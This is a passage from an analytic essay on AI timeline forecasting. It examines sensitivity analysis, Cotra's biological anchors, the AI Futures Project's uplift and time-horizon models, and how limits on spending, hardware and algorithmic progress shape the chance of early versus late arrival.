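| 10th percentile date (quantile) | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| 90th percentile date (quantile) | 63% | 6% | 36% |
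| Arrival by January 2030 (target) | 79% | 2% | 0% |
| Arrival by January 2044 (target) | 54% | 7% | 11% |
| Arrival after January 2060 (target) | 28% | 3% | 30% |
| Arrival by January 2030 (filtering) | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Arrival after January 2060 (filtering) | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Late growth has no effect on the chance of arrival by 2030 and a modest effect on the chance by 2044. Of the three inputs, it has the largest effect on the chance of arrival after 2060. Target indices and filtering both give these results.

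Unlike the target index, the quantile index ranks the requirement well above late growth at the 90th percentile. Part of the reason is that it measures effects at a different date, which at the 90th percentile with these priors is 2098, about 71 years away. It also counts years rather than hits and misses, and when supply grows by only 0.1 OOMs a year, each extra OOM of requirement adds ten years. The target index is better suited to asking whether TAI will arrive by 2060, and the quantile index to asking how late it might be. The three quantile indices in that row add up to 105%, which Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps show can happen when the inputs do not simply add.

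All these rankings depend on the priors. If late growth were 0.2 or 0.3 instead of 0.1 or 0.4, its index for arrival after 2060 would fall from 30% to 5%, slightly below that of early growth. Hart and Gremaud (2018) study this dependence in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*. There is little evidence about the distribution of long-run growth in AI spending, so a forecaster should at least try a second prior for it.

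### Inputs that act together or move together

The first-order indices for arrival by 2030 add up to 81%. The remaining 19% comes from the joint effect of the requirement and early growth, because a requirement between 2.1 and 3.9 OOMs leads to arrival by 2030 only if growth is also fast. For arrival after 2060, the share from joint effects is 38%.

Joint effects grow as the event becomes rarer. Il Idrissi and colleagues illustrate this with the sum of three independent normal variables, where more of the influence comes from the inputs jointly when the chance of passing the threshold is close to 0 or 1.

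In a more extreme case, a milestone arrives within three years only if spending, algorithms and the compute requirement are each in the most favourable fifth of their range. If the three inputs are independent, the chance of this is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Each input has a first-order index of about 3%, so an analyst who looked only at those indices would conclude that none of the inputs matters much. Yet each has a total-order index of 81%, because early arrival is impossible unless that input is in its most favourable fifth. Changing one input at a time from the centre would show no effect. Filtering would identify all three, since every early run has all three in the most favourable fifth.

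A one-at-a-time test cannot detect the effect of correlation between inputs, because it never moves two inputs together. Suppose fast early growth in the invented forecast always came with fast late growth, perhaps because investors who are enthusiastic now stay enthusiastic. The median would still be January 2044 and the chance of arrival by 2030 would still be 11.1%, but the chance of arrival after 2060 would rise from 27.3% to 33.6%.

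Correlation also makes the indices hard to interpret. In this example, late growth would now score 2% for arrival by 2030, the same as early growth, because a forecaster who knows late growth also knows early growth. Yet late growth has no effect until 2032. Il Idrissi and colleagues explain that Sobol indices divide the variance cleanly only when the inputs are independent.

One remedy is the *Shapley effect*, based on a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It adds the inputs to the analysis one by one, records how much each adds to the explained variance, and averages over every possible order. The shares are never negative and always sum to one. In the original independent forecast, the rule divides the joint 19% equally, which raises early growth's share from 2% to 11% for arrival by 2030. If the growth rates were perfectly correlated, both would get the same share, so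 the method still cannot show which one causes early arrival. The number of orders also grows quickly, reaching 3.6 million for ten inputs, although one can sample them at random.

### What a chart of medians can tell a reader

Some published forecasts report only how the median moves when each input changes. In a bar chart of these results, the longest bars mark the inputs that matter most for the median, over the ranges tested and with the other inputs held at the forecaster's values. Even that comparison is unreliable if the ranges are very different, such as a small change in one input and the full plausible range of another.

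Such a chart gives little information about the near-term tail. In the invented forecast, doubled late growth and faster early growth would have identical bars, although only faster early growth raises the chance of AI arriving by 2030. A very short bar could mean that the input is unimportant, that it widens both tails equally, or that it matters only in combination with something else.

Knowing when an input starts to act is more useful than knowing the length of its bar. If the input acts from the start and the forecaster has published the supply curve, the reader can roughly convert the bar into extra compute by the close date. Multiplying the bar's length in years by the growth rate of supply at the median gives the extra compute at the median, and the reader then takes the share of it that had built up by the close date. For faster early growth in the invented forecast, this converts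 a six-year bar into 0.9 extra OOMs by January 2030. Converting that into a probability also requires the low end of the requirement distribution, which a chart of medians leaves out.

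## The low end of the compute requirement and the chance of early arrival

A forecaster who wants the chance of TAI in the next few years needs only a small part of the requirement distribution. TAI has not arrived, so the requirement presumably lies above today's effective compute, S₀, and the rule P(T ≤ t) = F(S(t)) becomes

P(T ≤ t, given no arrival so far) = [F(S(t)) − F(S₀)] / [1 − F(S₀)].

The chance of arrival by year t is the probability that the compute requirement lies between today's supply and the supply at t, divided by the probability that it lies above today's supply. Moving probability from requirements ten orders of magnitude (OOMs) above today's supply to requirements fifteen OOMs above it changes neither number. In practice, the chance of arrival by 2030 depends mostly on how much probability the forecaster puts on requirements within about three OOMs of today's supply.

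### Cotra's anchors one by one

Cotra's six hypotheses, or anchors, each start from a biological quantity. Three of them describe training a neural network on roughly the scale of a brain, with 10^16 FLOP for each second of human-equivalent experience and about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The compute needed is then

training FLOP = (FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds of experience per training example) × (number of examples).

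Cotra called the middle term the effective horizon length and considered it her biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to master new skills over months may need months of experience for every example. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and grouped horizons into short (up to 17 minutes), medium (up to about 12 days) and long (up to 32 years). Each step up raises the median compute requirement by about 3.5 orders of magnitude.

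The *lifetime anchor* starts from the computation in a human brain between birth and age 32, about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra set the median three orders of magnitude higher, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. Cotra gave this anchor a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude, with a long upper tail.

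The *genome anchor* keeps the brain-scale computation and assumes training examples that last years, but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, 750 million. The size of the genome is well known, so this distribution is narrower than those of the neural network anchors. Cotra doubted the anchor because it implied that training a mouse-scale model to pick up new games quickly would have cost about $2 million in 2020, and nobody had managed it.

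The *evolution anchor* is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP. It has a spread of about 5 orders of magnitude, with a long lower tail because researchers could probably improve on natural selection.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight | Probability at or below 10^29 | Probability from 10^29 to 10^32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
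| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| None of these | larger | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | 100% | 8.3% | 17.2% |

The medians and weights are Cotra's. The last two columns come from a simplified reconstruction that puts a normal distribution around each median, with an invented standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude.

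The 10^29 mark is a rough estimate of today's effective compute, measured in 2020 algorithms. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, and Astral Codex Ten reports Epoch's estimate that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or about one order of magnitude. Six years of that growth adds about six orders of magnitude, and another three years would take the largest run to 10^32 FLOP near the end of 2029.

Half of the probability between 10^29 and 10^32 comes from the short-horizon anchor, which has a fifth of the weight. Another quarter comes from the medium-horizon anchor. The long-horizon and evolution anchors and the reserve for larger requirements hold 35% of the weight but supply less than 1% of the probability in this range. In this framework, the chance of TAI by 2030 therefore depends mostly on whether short training examples are enough.

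Dividing 17.2% by the 91.7% that lies above 10^29 gives an 18.7% chance that 10^32 is enough. The invented spread has little effect on this result, which is about 19% with a standard deviation of either 2 or 3 OOMs.

Astral Codex Ten says that keeping only the hours-to-days anchor would barely change the model's estimates. That is about right for the median. In the reconstruction, giving the medium-horizon anchor the whole 90% lowers the median requirement from 10^35.5 to 10^34.9. But the chance that one more order of magnitude is enough falls from 5% to 2%, because the change removes the lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

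The same article rules out the anchor for tasks of a few seconds because AI can already do most such tasks. I don't think that follows from Cotra's definition, which concerns the length of training examples, not the length of tasks a finished model can do. Her short-horizon median is still about two orders of magnitude above today's supply.

### Ruling out amounts that developers have already reached

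Cotra ruled out low values as of 2020, reasoning that if a training run of ordinary size could produce a transformative model, some company would already have trained one. She set the probability to zero below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the training run for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system. Between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, she cut the probability by a fraction that fell steadily to zero. She then rescaled each anchor's distribution to sum to one.

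Cutting off the low end removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of any other's. Rescaling the remaining probability within each anchor hides this loss, so an anchor that fits the evidence badly should also lose weight relative to the others. Cotra says she allowed for this when she chose the weights, by judgement rather than by formula. She describes the evidence as almost a factor of two against the lifetime anchor, while a 30% loss alone would give a factor of about 1.4.

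Her published curve reflects evidence only up to 2020. The reconstruction puts 8.3% of the probability at or below 10^29, close to the 8% that her model gives for arrival by 2030. Her projected supply for 2030 was therefore probably near 10^29, which the industry seems to have reached about four years early. If so, nearly all the probability behind her 2030 figure was for amounts of compute that have now been reached without producing TAI, and it makes little sense to quote the 8% today.

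This depends on counting better algorithms as compute. If algorithms had improved by only 30% a year, as Cotra assumed, today's supply would be nearer 10^27, and the probability that the requirement falls within the amounts already reached would be only 3%.

How sharply to cut is also a matter of judgement. Cotra's requirement assumes that researchers have two to five years to work out how to use the compute. The industry reached 10^29 only recently, so a run of that size might still be enough once people learn how to use it, which argues for a gradual cut below 10^29. Cotra also penalises values above the largest run, because AlphaStar cost around $1 million to train and companies could have spent far more if they had expected a large profit. Developers now spend much closer to their limits, so the fact that nobody has tried a larger run is weaker evidence than it was in 2020.

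| What the forecaster rules out | Chance that 10^32 is enough | Median requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 10^35.0 |
| Everything up to 10^27, fading to nothing at 10^29 | 21% | 10^35.3 |
| Everything up to 10^29 | 19% | 10^35.5 |
| Everything up to 10^29, fading to nothing at 10^33 | 9% | 10^36.2 |

The last row moves Cotra's own rule up by six OOMs. Its chance of early arrival is less than half that of the row above, while the median requirement differs by less than one OOM. I would trust the second and third rows more, for the reason about spending, but the anchors don't settle the matter.

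### What loose bounds leave open

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defended Cotra's method while accepting most of the criticisms of it. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build TAI through one enormous run of trial and error, and he expected obstacles other than compute. In his view, the anchors could not pinpoint a year but could show which probabilities would be hard to defend.

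He put the chance of TAI by 2060 at 50% and could sympathise with anything from 25% to 75%. For 2100 he gave two thirds, with a range from one third to about 90%. For 2036 he said only that the chance was at least 10%, though he could sympathise with 40% or 50%.

Karnofsky's later ranges depend largely on compute. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford the largest training runs that seemed likely to be necessary by 2060, so a sceptic has to explain what other obstacle would remain. His 2036 range depends on other considerations, including some researchers' intuition that Cotra gives too little weight to the anchors that require less compute, the possibility that profits and investment reinforce each other, and doubt that fifteen years is long enough to assemble the right training data. A range from 10% to 50% is consistent with the anchors, but it is very wide for a funder deciding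 how much to spend on preparing for early arrival.

His case for an upper limit also used a supply projection that now looks too low. He wrote that if long training examples proved necessary, it was hard to imagine enough compute being available by 2036. At 10.7-fold growth a year, supply would reach the long-horizon median of 10^38 around 2035. Growth may well slow before then, but the case for the limit is weaker than it was.

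One of Cotra's calculations shows how much the low end depends on judgement. Suppose a fraction q of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and the compute requirement by about five orders of magnitude. Nobody has measured q for a transformative model.

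### Setting the requirement from measured trends

Forecasters can now also choose a quantity that tracks AI progress, decide what value it would have at the milestone, and work out how much more effective compute is needed to reach it. Because this method starts from today's measured level, it puts no probability on requirements that the compute supply has already passed.

The AI Futures Project uses this method to forecast its Automated Coder (AC). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead set the compute requirement in three ways: from METR's time horizons, from *coding uplift* (how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers), and from the revenue of the leading AI developer. Each gives its own forecast, and the project combines the three using weights that differ by author.

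The time-horizon anchor, the oldest of the three, depends on the horizon's current doubling time and the horizon at which a system would count as an AC, both of which are hard to estimate. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the horizon he requires, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his doubling time of four months. He had also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Together with some smaller changes, Kokotajlo's revisions moved his median date for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028.

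Measured horizons also depend heavily on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI will have a time horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability by the end of 2026, but hours or days at 90% reliability. A forecaster who used the wrong figure could put the AC in the past or many doublings away.

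### How much harder each doubling gets

The time-horizon anchor contains a parameter called the *doubling difficulty growth factor*, which sets how much more progress each doubling of the horizon takes than the one before. Call it g. If effective compute grows steadily and the next doubling takes d months, n doublings take

d × (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹) months.

If g = 1, the horizon grows exponentially. If g is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite after d/(1 − g) months. If g is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

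As an illustration, if the first doubling takes 4 months and each later doubling takes g times as long as the one before, a milestone ten doublings away arrives after 40 months with g = 1, 26 months with g = 0.9, and 104 months, nearly nine years, with g = 1.2. The first three doublings take 12, 10.8 and 14.6 months, so the three cases would be hard to distinguish with about a year of measurements. Small errors in g therefore have a large effect on when distant milestones arrive, but little effect on those a few doublings away.

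Thomas Kwa of METR reported in February 2026 that this parameter could move the AI Futures Project's date for the AC from 2028 to 2049. He left time horizon out of his own model because he thought it was too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value, and he expected estimates of uplift to give much tighter ranges. By August, the AI Futures Project had come to a similar view and gave uplift the most weight, partly because the uplift that corresponds to an AC is easier to judge.

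### Kokotajlo's uplift model

The simplest version of the uplift anchor assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one removes the speed that engineers would have without AI, so a 2x uplift counts as 1 and a 3x uplift as 2. If u₀ is today's uplift, u_AC is the uplift at the milestone and d is the doubling time, then

months to AC = d × log₂[(u_AC − 1) / (u₀ − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, an uplift of 20x at the AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. If the count starts in mid-August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028.

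| Parameters | Months to AC | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift at AC 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |

Most of these values have some evidence behind them, but the 7-month doubling time is invented. A METR study found uplifts between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR believed were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. The 4x figure is the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026. The AC is at 32x in the project's full model, which Kokotajlo thinks is a little high.

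The wait depends only logarithmically on today's uplift and the uplift at the milestone (u_AC), so doubling u_AC − 1 adds just one doubling time. The wait is directly proportional to the doubling time, so an error there changes it by the same percentage. Changing one value at a time, arrival by the end of 2027, about 16.5 months from the start, would require a doubling time of about 3.9 months, an uplift today of 2.9x, or an uplift at the milestone of only 11x.

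Smaller errors can also put the AC's arrival before the end of 2027 if they occur together, for example an uplift of 2.5x today and a doubling time of 4.4 months.

The doubling time is the weakest of the three estimates. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25x with a model released in September 2025 and 4x with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later, which would mean that uplift minus one doubled every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date, so the AI Futures Project adjusts the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses 5 months because colleagues he respects think progress is slower. With 3.5 months, the AC would arrive in November 2027, half a year earlier than he forecasts.

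Staff may well overstate their uplift. If they overstate uplift minus one by the same factor each time, the error doesn't affect the doubling time, although the estimate of today's uplift would still be too high. But the 1.25x figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4x figure is a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth could come from the difference in what the surveys measure.

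In the full model, the trend speeds up near the milestone because AI takes over the remaining coding tasks and automated research feeds back into progress. The simple formula's dates are therefore slightly late if the other parameters are right.

### The revenue anchor and the agreement between anchors

The revenue anchor fits an exponential curve relating AI capability, measured by Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, to the leading developer's annual revenue. So far, revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been gaining about 15 points a year. The median forecast is for revenue growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year.

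They then guess what revenue a company would have when it first had an AC. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a guess that is three times too high makes the predicted date about seven months too late. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for serving customers, which are both weak indicators of coding ability.

All three anchors gave similar dates for the AC, and Kokotajlo is slightly more confident as a result. I'd give this agreement less weight than agreement among three independent forecasts, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and used the same projections of compute and research staff to convert each requirement into a date. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views, and Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

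Kokotajlo still expects the AC sooner than Lifland does. The AI Futures Project guesses that, apart from their explicit parameters, the biggest reason is a difference in intuition about how far to extrapolate from today's coding agents.

### Evidence from November 2026

METR has since investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that AI speeds up progress by about 1.7x. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the AC, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

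METR's figure measures the overall pace of progress, so it can't go straight into the uplift formula. Coding is only one input to research, so speeding it up speeds up progress by less. Kwa's model allows a rough conversion, because in it research output rises with the labour speed-up raised to a power of at most about 0.35. At 0.35, a 1.7x gain in output needs a labour speed-up of about 4.6x, close to Anthropic's survey figure. If the speed-up is 4.6x in November 2026 and the other inputs are Kokotajlo's medians, the AC arrives in November 2027.

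The same conversion gives autumn 2028 if progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, and spring 2027 if it is 3 times as fast. The calculation also assumes that the whole gain comes from extra labour, and lower powers imply implausibly large speed-ups. It is therefore better as a check on the direction of the update than as a forecast.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. It also notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. *Quickly, There’s No Time* welcomes the shift to earlier dates but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

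*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds contrary evidence at OpenAI, where the length of tasks that AI completes at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The article uses little or no Anthropic data, so both findings could be correct. If OpenAI's experience is more typical, the time-horizon anchor sets the compute requirement too close to today's level, and the error would be proportionally largest in the near-term tail.

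## Spending ceilings, hardware slowdowns and limits on algorithmic progress

The largest training runs gain three orders of magnitude of effective compute in about three years at the recent pace, but would take seven or eight years at the pace Cotra assumed. The pace in the 2030s depends on how long developers can keep raising their spending, how much cheaper chips get, and how much more efficiency researchers can find in algorithms. Cotra put a limit on each of these, and when each limit starts to bind determines which part of her distribution it moves.

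### Cotra's three supply curves

Spending, hardware and algorithms each follow a logistic curve in Cotra's model, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the role of compute in timeline forecasts. A quantity x on such a curve obeys

dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K),

where r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. Growth still runs at 90% of its initial rate when x has reached a tenth of the ceiling, and at half when x has reached half of it. Measured in OOMs, the curve is nearly a straight line that bends shortly before the ceiling.

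| Input | Value in 2025 | Growth | Ceiling | Ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | doubles every 2.5 years | 1% of the largest economy's GDP | about 2047 |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | doubles every 2.5 years | 10^24 | about 2078 |
| Algorithms, lifetime and short-horizon anchors | – | requirement halves every 3.5 and 3 years | 2 OOMs | 2048 and 2045 |
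| Algorithms, genome and medium-horizon anchors | – | halves every 3 and 2 years | 3 OOMs | 2055 and 2045 |
| Algorithms, long-horizon and evolution anchors | – | halves every 2 years | 4 and 5 OOMs | 2052 and 2058 |

The dates in the last column come from holding each growth rate constant until growth hits its ceiling, so the real curves start to slow a few years earlier.

Cotra worked backwards from what a company could spend by 2040 to get her growth rate for spending. The leading AI companies held $50–100 billion in cash, had market values about ten times as large, and could perhaps borrow up to half their market value. She concluded that by 2040 one of them could spend hundreds of billions on building a transformative model, including about $100 billion on the final training run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling roughly every two years, and Epoch AI gives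 two years as her figure. The table uses 2.5 years, the value in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Cotra reviewed. With two-year doublings, spending would reach its ceiling around 2042.

Cotra based the ceiling on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which each cost around 0.5% of US GDP for about four years. She doubled that share to 1% because she expected AI to be more valuable. The exact share matters little, because raising it to 2% of GDP adds 0.3 OOMs of supply, or about two years of growth in the 2050s of her model.

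Cotra called her hardware forecast the least robust in the report and thought it became much less reliable after about 2040. She allowed a little over 6 OOMs of improvement by 2100, about half as many as chips gained between the 1960s and the 2020s. For the first twenty years she could account for a 144-fold gain: a factor of 3 from better transistors, 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and 8 from cheaper production once chip designs change more slowly. The last factor would help offset a slowdown in technical progress, because manufacturers could then spread their development costs over more chips.

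In 2022 Ajeya Cotra raised her starting value for hardware to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, almost ten times her earlier figure. She did so because a newer chip was two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers were using more of each chip's capacity.

### Which part of her forecast each ceiling moves

Combining these supply curves with the simplified reconstruction of Cotra's requirement distribution gives a 6% chance of arrival by 2030, a median of 2048 and an 82% chance by 2100. Cotra's published figures are 8%, 2052 and 78%. The reconstruction's median is four years earlier partly because its curves have sharp corners instead of gradual bends, but it is close enough to show the effect of removing one ceiling.

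| Ceiling removed | Chance by 2030 | Median | Chance after 2060, or never | Chance after 2100, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 2048 | 34% | 18% |
| Spending | 6% | 2048 | 24% | 10% |
| Hardware | 6% | 2048 | 34% | 12% |
| Algorithms | 6% | 2047 | 25% | 10% |
| All three | 6% | 2047 | 19% | 10% |

The ceilings mainly affect the long tail. None of them changes the chance by 2030, and together they move the median by only about a year. The hardware ceiling has no effect before 2078. The last column cannot fall below 10%, because Cotra reserves that much probability for larger requirements.

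*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* similarly attributes the late flattening of her curve mostly to the assumed limits on algorithms and hardware prices. The evolution anchor, for example, reaches a 50% chance only around 2090 and is still near 50% in 2100. After 2078 only GDP grows in the model, at 3% a year, so another tenfold increase in supply would take 78 years.

The ceilings in Cotra's model hardly affect the median because they take effect at about the same time as the median or later. An earlier ceiling would change the median a lot. In the invented example, supply grows by 1 OOM a year until a slowdown in January 2032 and by 0.25 OOMs a year afterwards, and the mean requirement is 8 OOMs. In the next table, only the date of the slowdown changes.

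| Slowdown begins in January | Chance by January 2030 | Median | Chance after January 2060, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 7.5% | 2053 | 33.1% |
| 2030 | 10.6% | 2050 | 26.6% |
| 2032 (baseline) | 10.6% | 2044 | 15.9% |
| 2035 | 10.6% | 2035 | 5.9% |
| 2039 | 10.6% | 2035 | 1.0% |

If growth did not slow, supply would reach 8 OOMs in January 2035. For each year before then that the slowdown starts, the median moves three years later, because one year of fast growth adds as many OOMs as four years of slow growth. A slowdown after 2035 does not change the median and affects only the long tail. The chance of arrival by 2030 changes only if the slowdown starts before 2030.

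### The tournament's forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides an outside check on Cotra's supply inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on existential risks. Three of the quantities they forecast were close to Cotra's inputs: the price of computation and the cost of the largest AI experiment in 2024, 2030 and 2050, and the efficiency of training image classifiers in 2024 and 2030.

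Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question. Hadshar took their median answers, inferred growth rates from them, and put the results into Cotra's spreadsheet without changing her requirement distribution.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $70 million | $10 million |
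| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Halving time of the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Chance by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Chance by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Chance by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median | 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

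Cotra's median in this table is her rounded personal date. Hadshar treats the two outer columns as the ends of a 90% confidence interval. The true interval is probably narrower, since each column sets every input to an extreme at once.

Of the inputs Hadshar compared, spending growth explains the most of the gap between Cotra and the superforecasters, and hardware prices explain much of the rest. Her comparison covers the whole curve and the median. Putting the superforecasters' values into the reconstruction one at a time shows how each affects the early part of the curve separately from the middle.

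| Value changed to the superforecasters' median | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 53% |
| Starting cost of the largest run | 2.6% | 42% |
| Doubling time of spending | 4.8% | 35% |
| Halving time of compute prices | 5.3% | 42% |

Hadshar found that the growth rate of spending lowers the forecast chance for 2050 the most. For 2030, the starting cost matters much more, because five years are too few for different growth rates to open a large gap. Checking the cost of the largest run in 2022 would therefore have improved a 2030 forecast more than debating the trend.

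By 2023 the starting cost was also the easiest input to check. The largest known training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024, even though they made their forecasts about two years after Cotra's report and for an earlier date. It had cost less than a tenth of the $1 billion Cotra expected for 2025, a figure she became less confident in after technology shares fell in 2022. Cotra and the superforecasters both underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, but the superforecasters did so by more.

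Many of the tournament's participants estimated spending by multiplying current costs by a modest factor, while Cotra started from what companies could afford. Her starting figure was too high, but her method looks better in hindsight because current costs are a poor guide to spending that grows several-fold a year.

Faster algorithmic progress does little to offset the superforecasters' other inputs. Their halving time of 1.6 years comes from a narrow image-recognition task, and Hadshar found that lengthening it to 2.7 years, to allow for the difference between that task and TAI, hardly changed the results. Much of the reason is that total algorithmic progress is capped. At 1.6 years per halving, the short-horizon anchor reaches its cap of 2 OOMs by 2036, and a longer halving time delays the same gain by some years.

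With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but they did not believe that result. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance at 3.75%, defining TAI as a year in which world GDP is more than 15% above its previous peak. They gave AGI a 13% chance by the same date, so they must have thought AGI could arrive without such growth. Their low TAI figure reflects doubts about Cotra's requirement, or about compute as the bottleneck, that the comparison could not measure.

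Newer inputs shift forecasts from the same kind of model in the opposite direction. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's Direct Approach model, with its default settings, gives a median TAI date of 2036 and a 70% chance of TAI by 2050. Those settings extrapolate historical trends and do not represent the considered view of Epoch's staff.

### Where Cotra's growth rates went wrong

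Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared Cotra's inputs with Epoch's measurements from 2020 to 2025. Cotra was fairly close on spending and hardware prices. She ignored the length of training runs, which also grew. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when the measured rate was about 200%. Each year, compute for the largest runs grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient, for a combined increase of 10.7-fold.

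Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model. Later work found that measured progress varies about tenfold depending on the task and is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component.

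Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth a year. Cotra's inputs from 2025 onward multiply to only about 2.5-fold, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, a year, so his figure may include the rapid increase in spending that she assumed for 2020 to 2025. If so, her error for the years ahead is larger than he suggests.

The faster algorithmic progress has already exceeded some of Cotra's caps. Tripling every year for five years is a gain of 2.4 OOMs, while she allowed the lifetime and short-horizon anchors 2 OOMs in total until 2100. At the same rate, the medium-horizon anchor would reach its cap of 3 OOMs in a little over six years. Her caps apply to progress on a transformative task, which nobody can measure directly, but a limit for the whole century that the industry passed by 2025 is hard to defend.

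The error affects the median and the probability of early arrival differently. Effective compute is now about 10^29 FLOP, roughly two orders of magnitude more than Cotra's inputs imply for late 2026. Even if growth fell back to her rate tomorrow, this lead would bring the median forward by about five years. It would not raise the chance of TAI in the next three years in the same way, because TAI did not arrive as compute grew to 10^29 FLOP, which rules out requirements up to that amount. That chance depends on how fast effective compute grows from here.

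The reconstruction's median requirement is 10^35.5 if everything up to 10^29 is ruled out. At Cotra's 0.4 OOMs a year, the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is about 6% and the median is 2043. At 10.7-fold growth, about 1 OOM a year, the chance is about 19% and the median is early 2033. Correcting the growth rate roughly triples the near-term chance and brings the median forward by about ten years, but the earlier median holds only if growth continues at that rate until the early 2030s.

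This makes it harder to get a median of 2030 from the growth rates alone. An update of Davidson's model that reached 2030 with similar growth rates also cut the estimated requirement for AGI from 10^36 to about 10^32 FLOP, because AI systems could already do some research tasks. Four OOMs take four years at the current pace. The faster growth and the lower requirement both contribute to the new date, but only the faster growth comes from Epoch's measurements of inputs.

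### Whether growth slows around 2030

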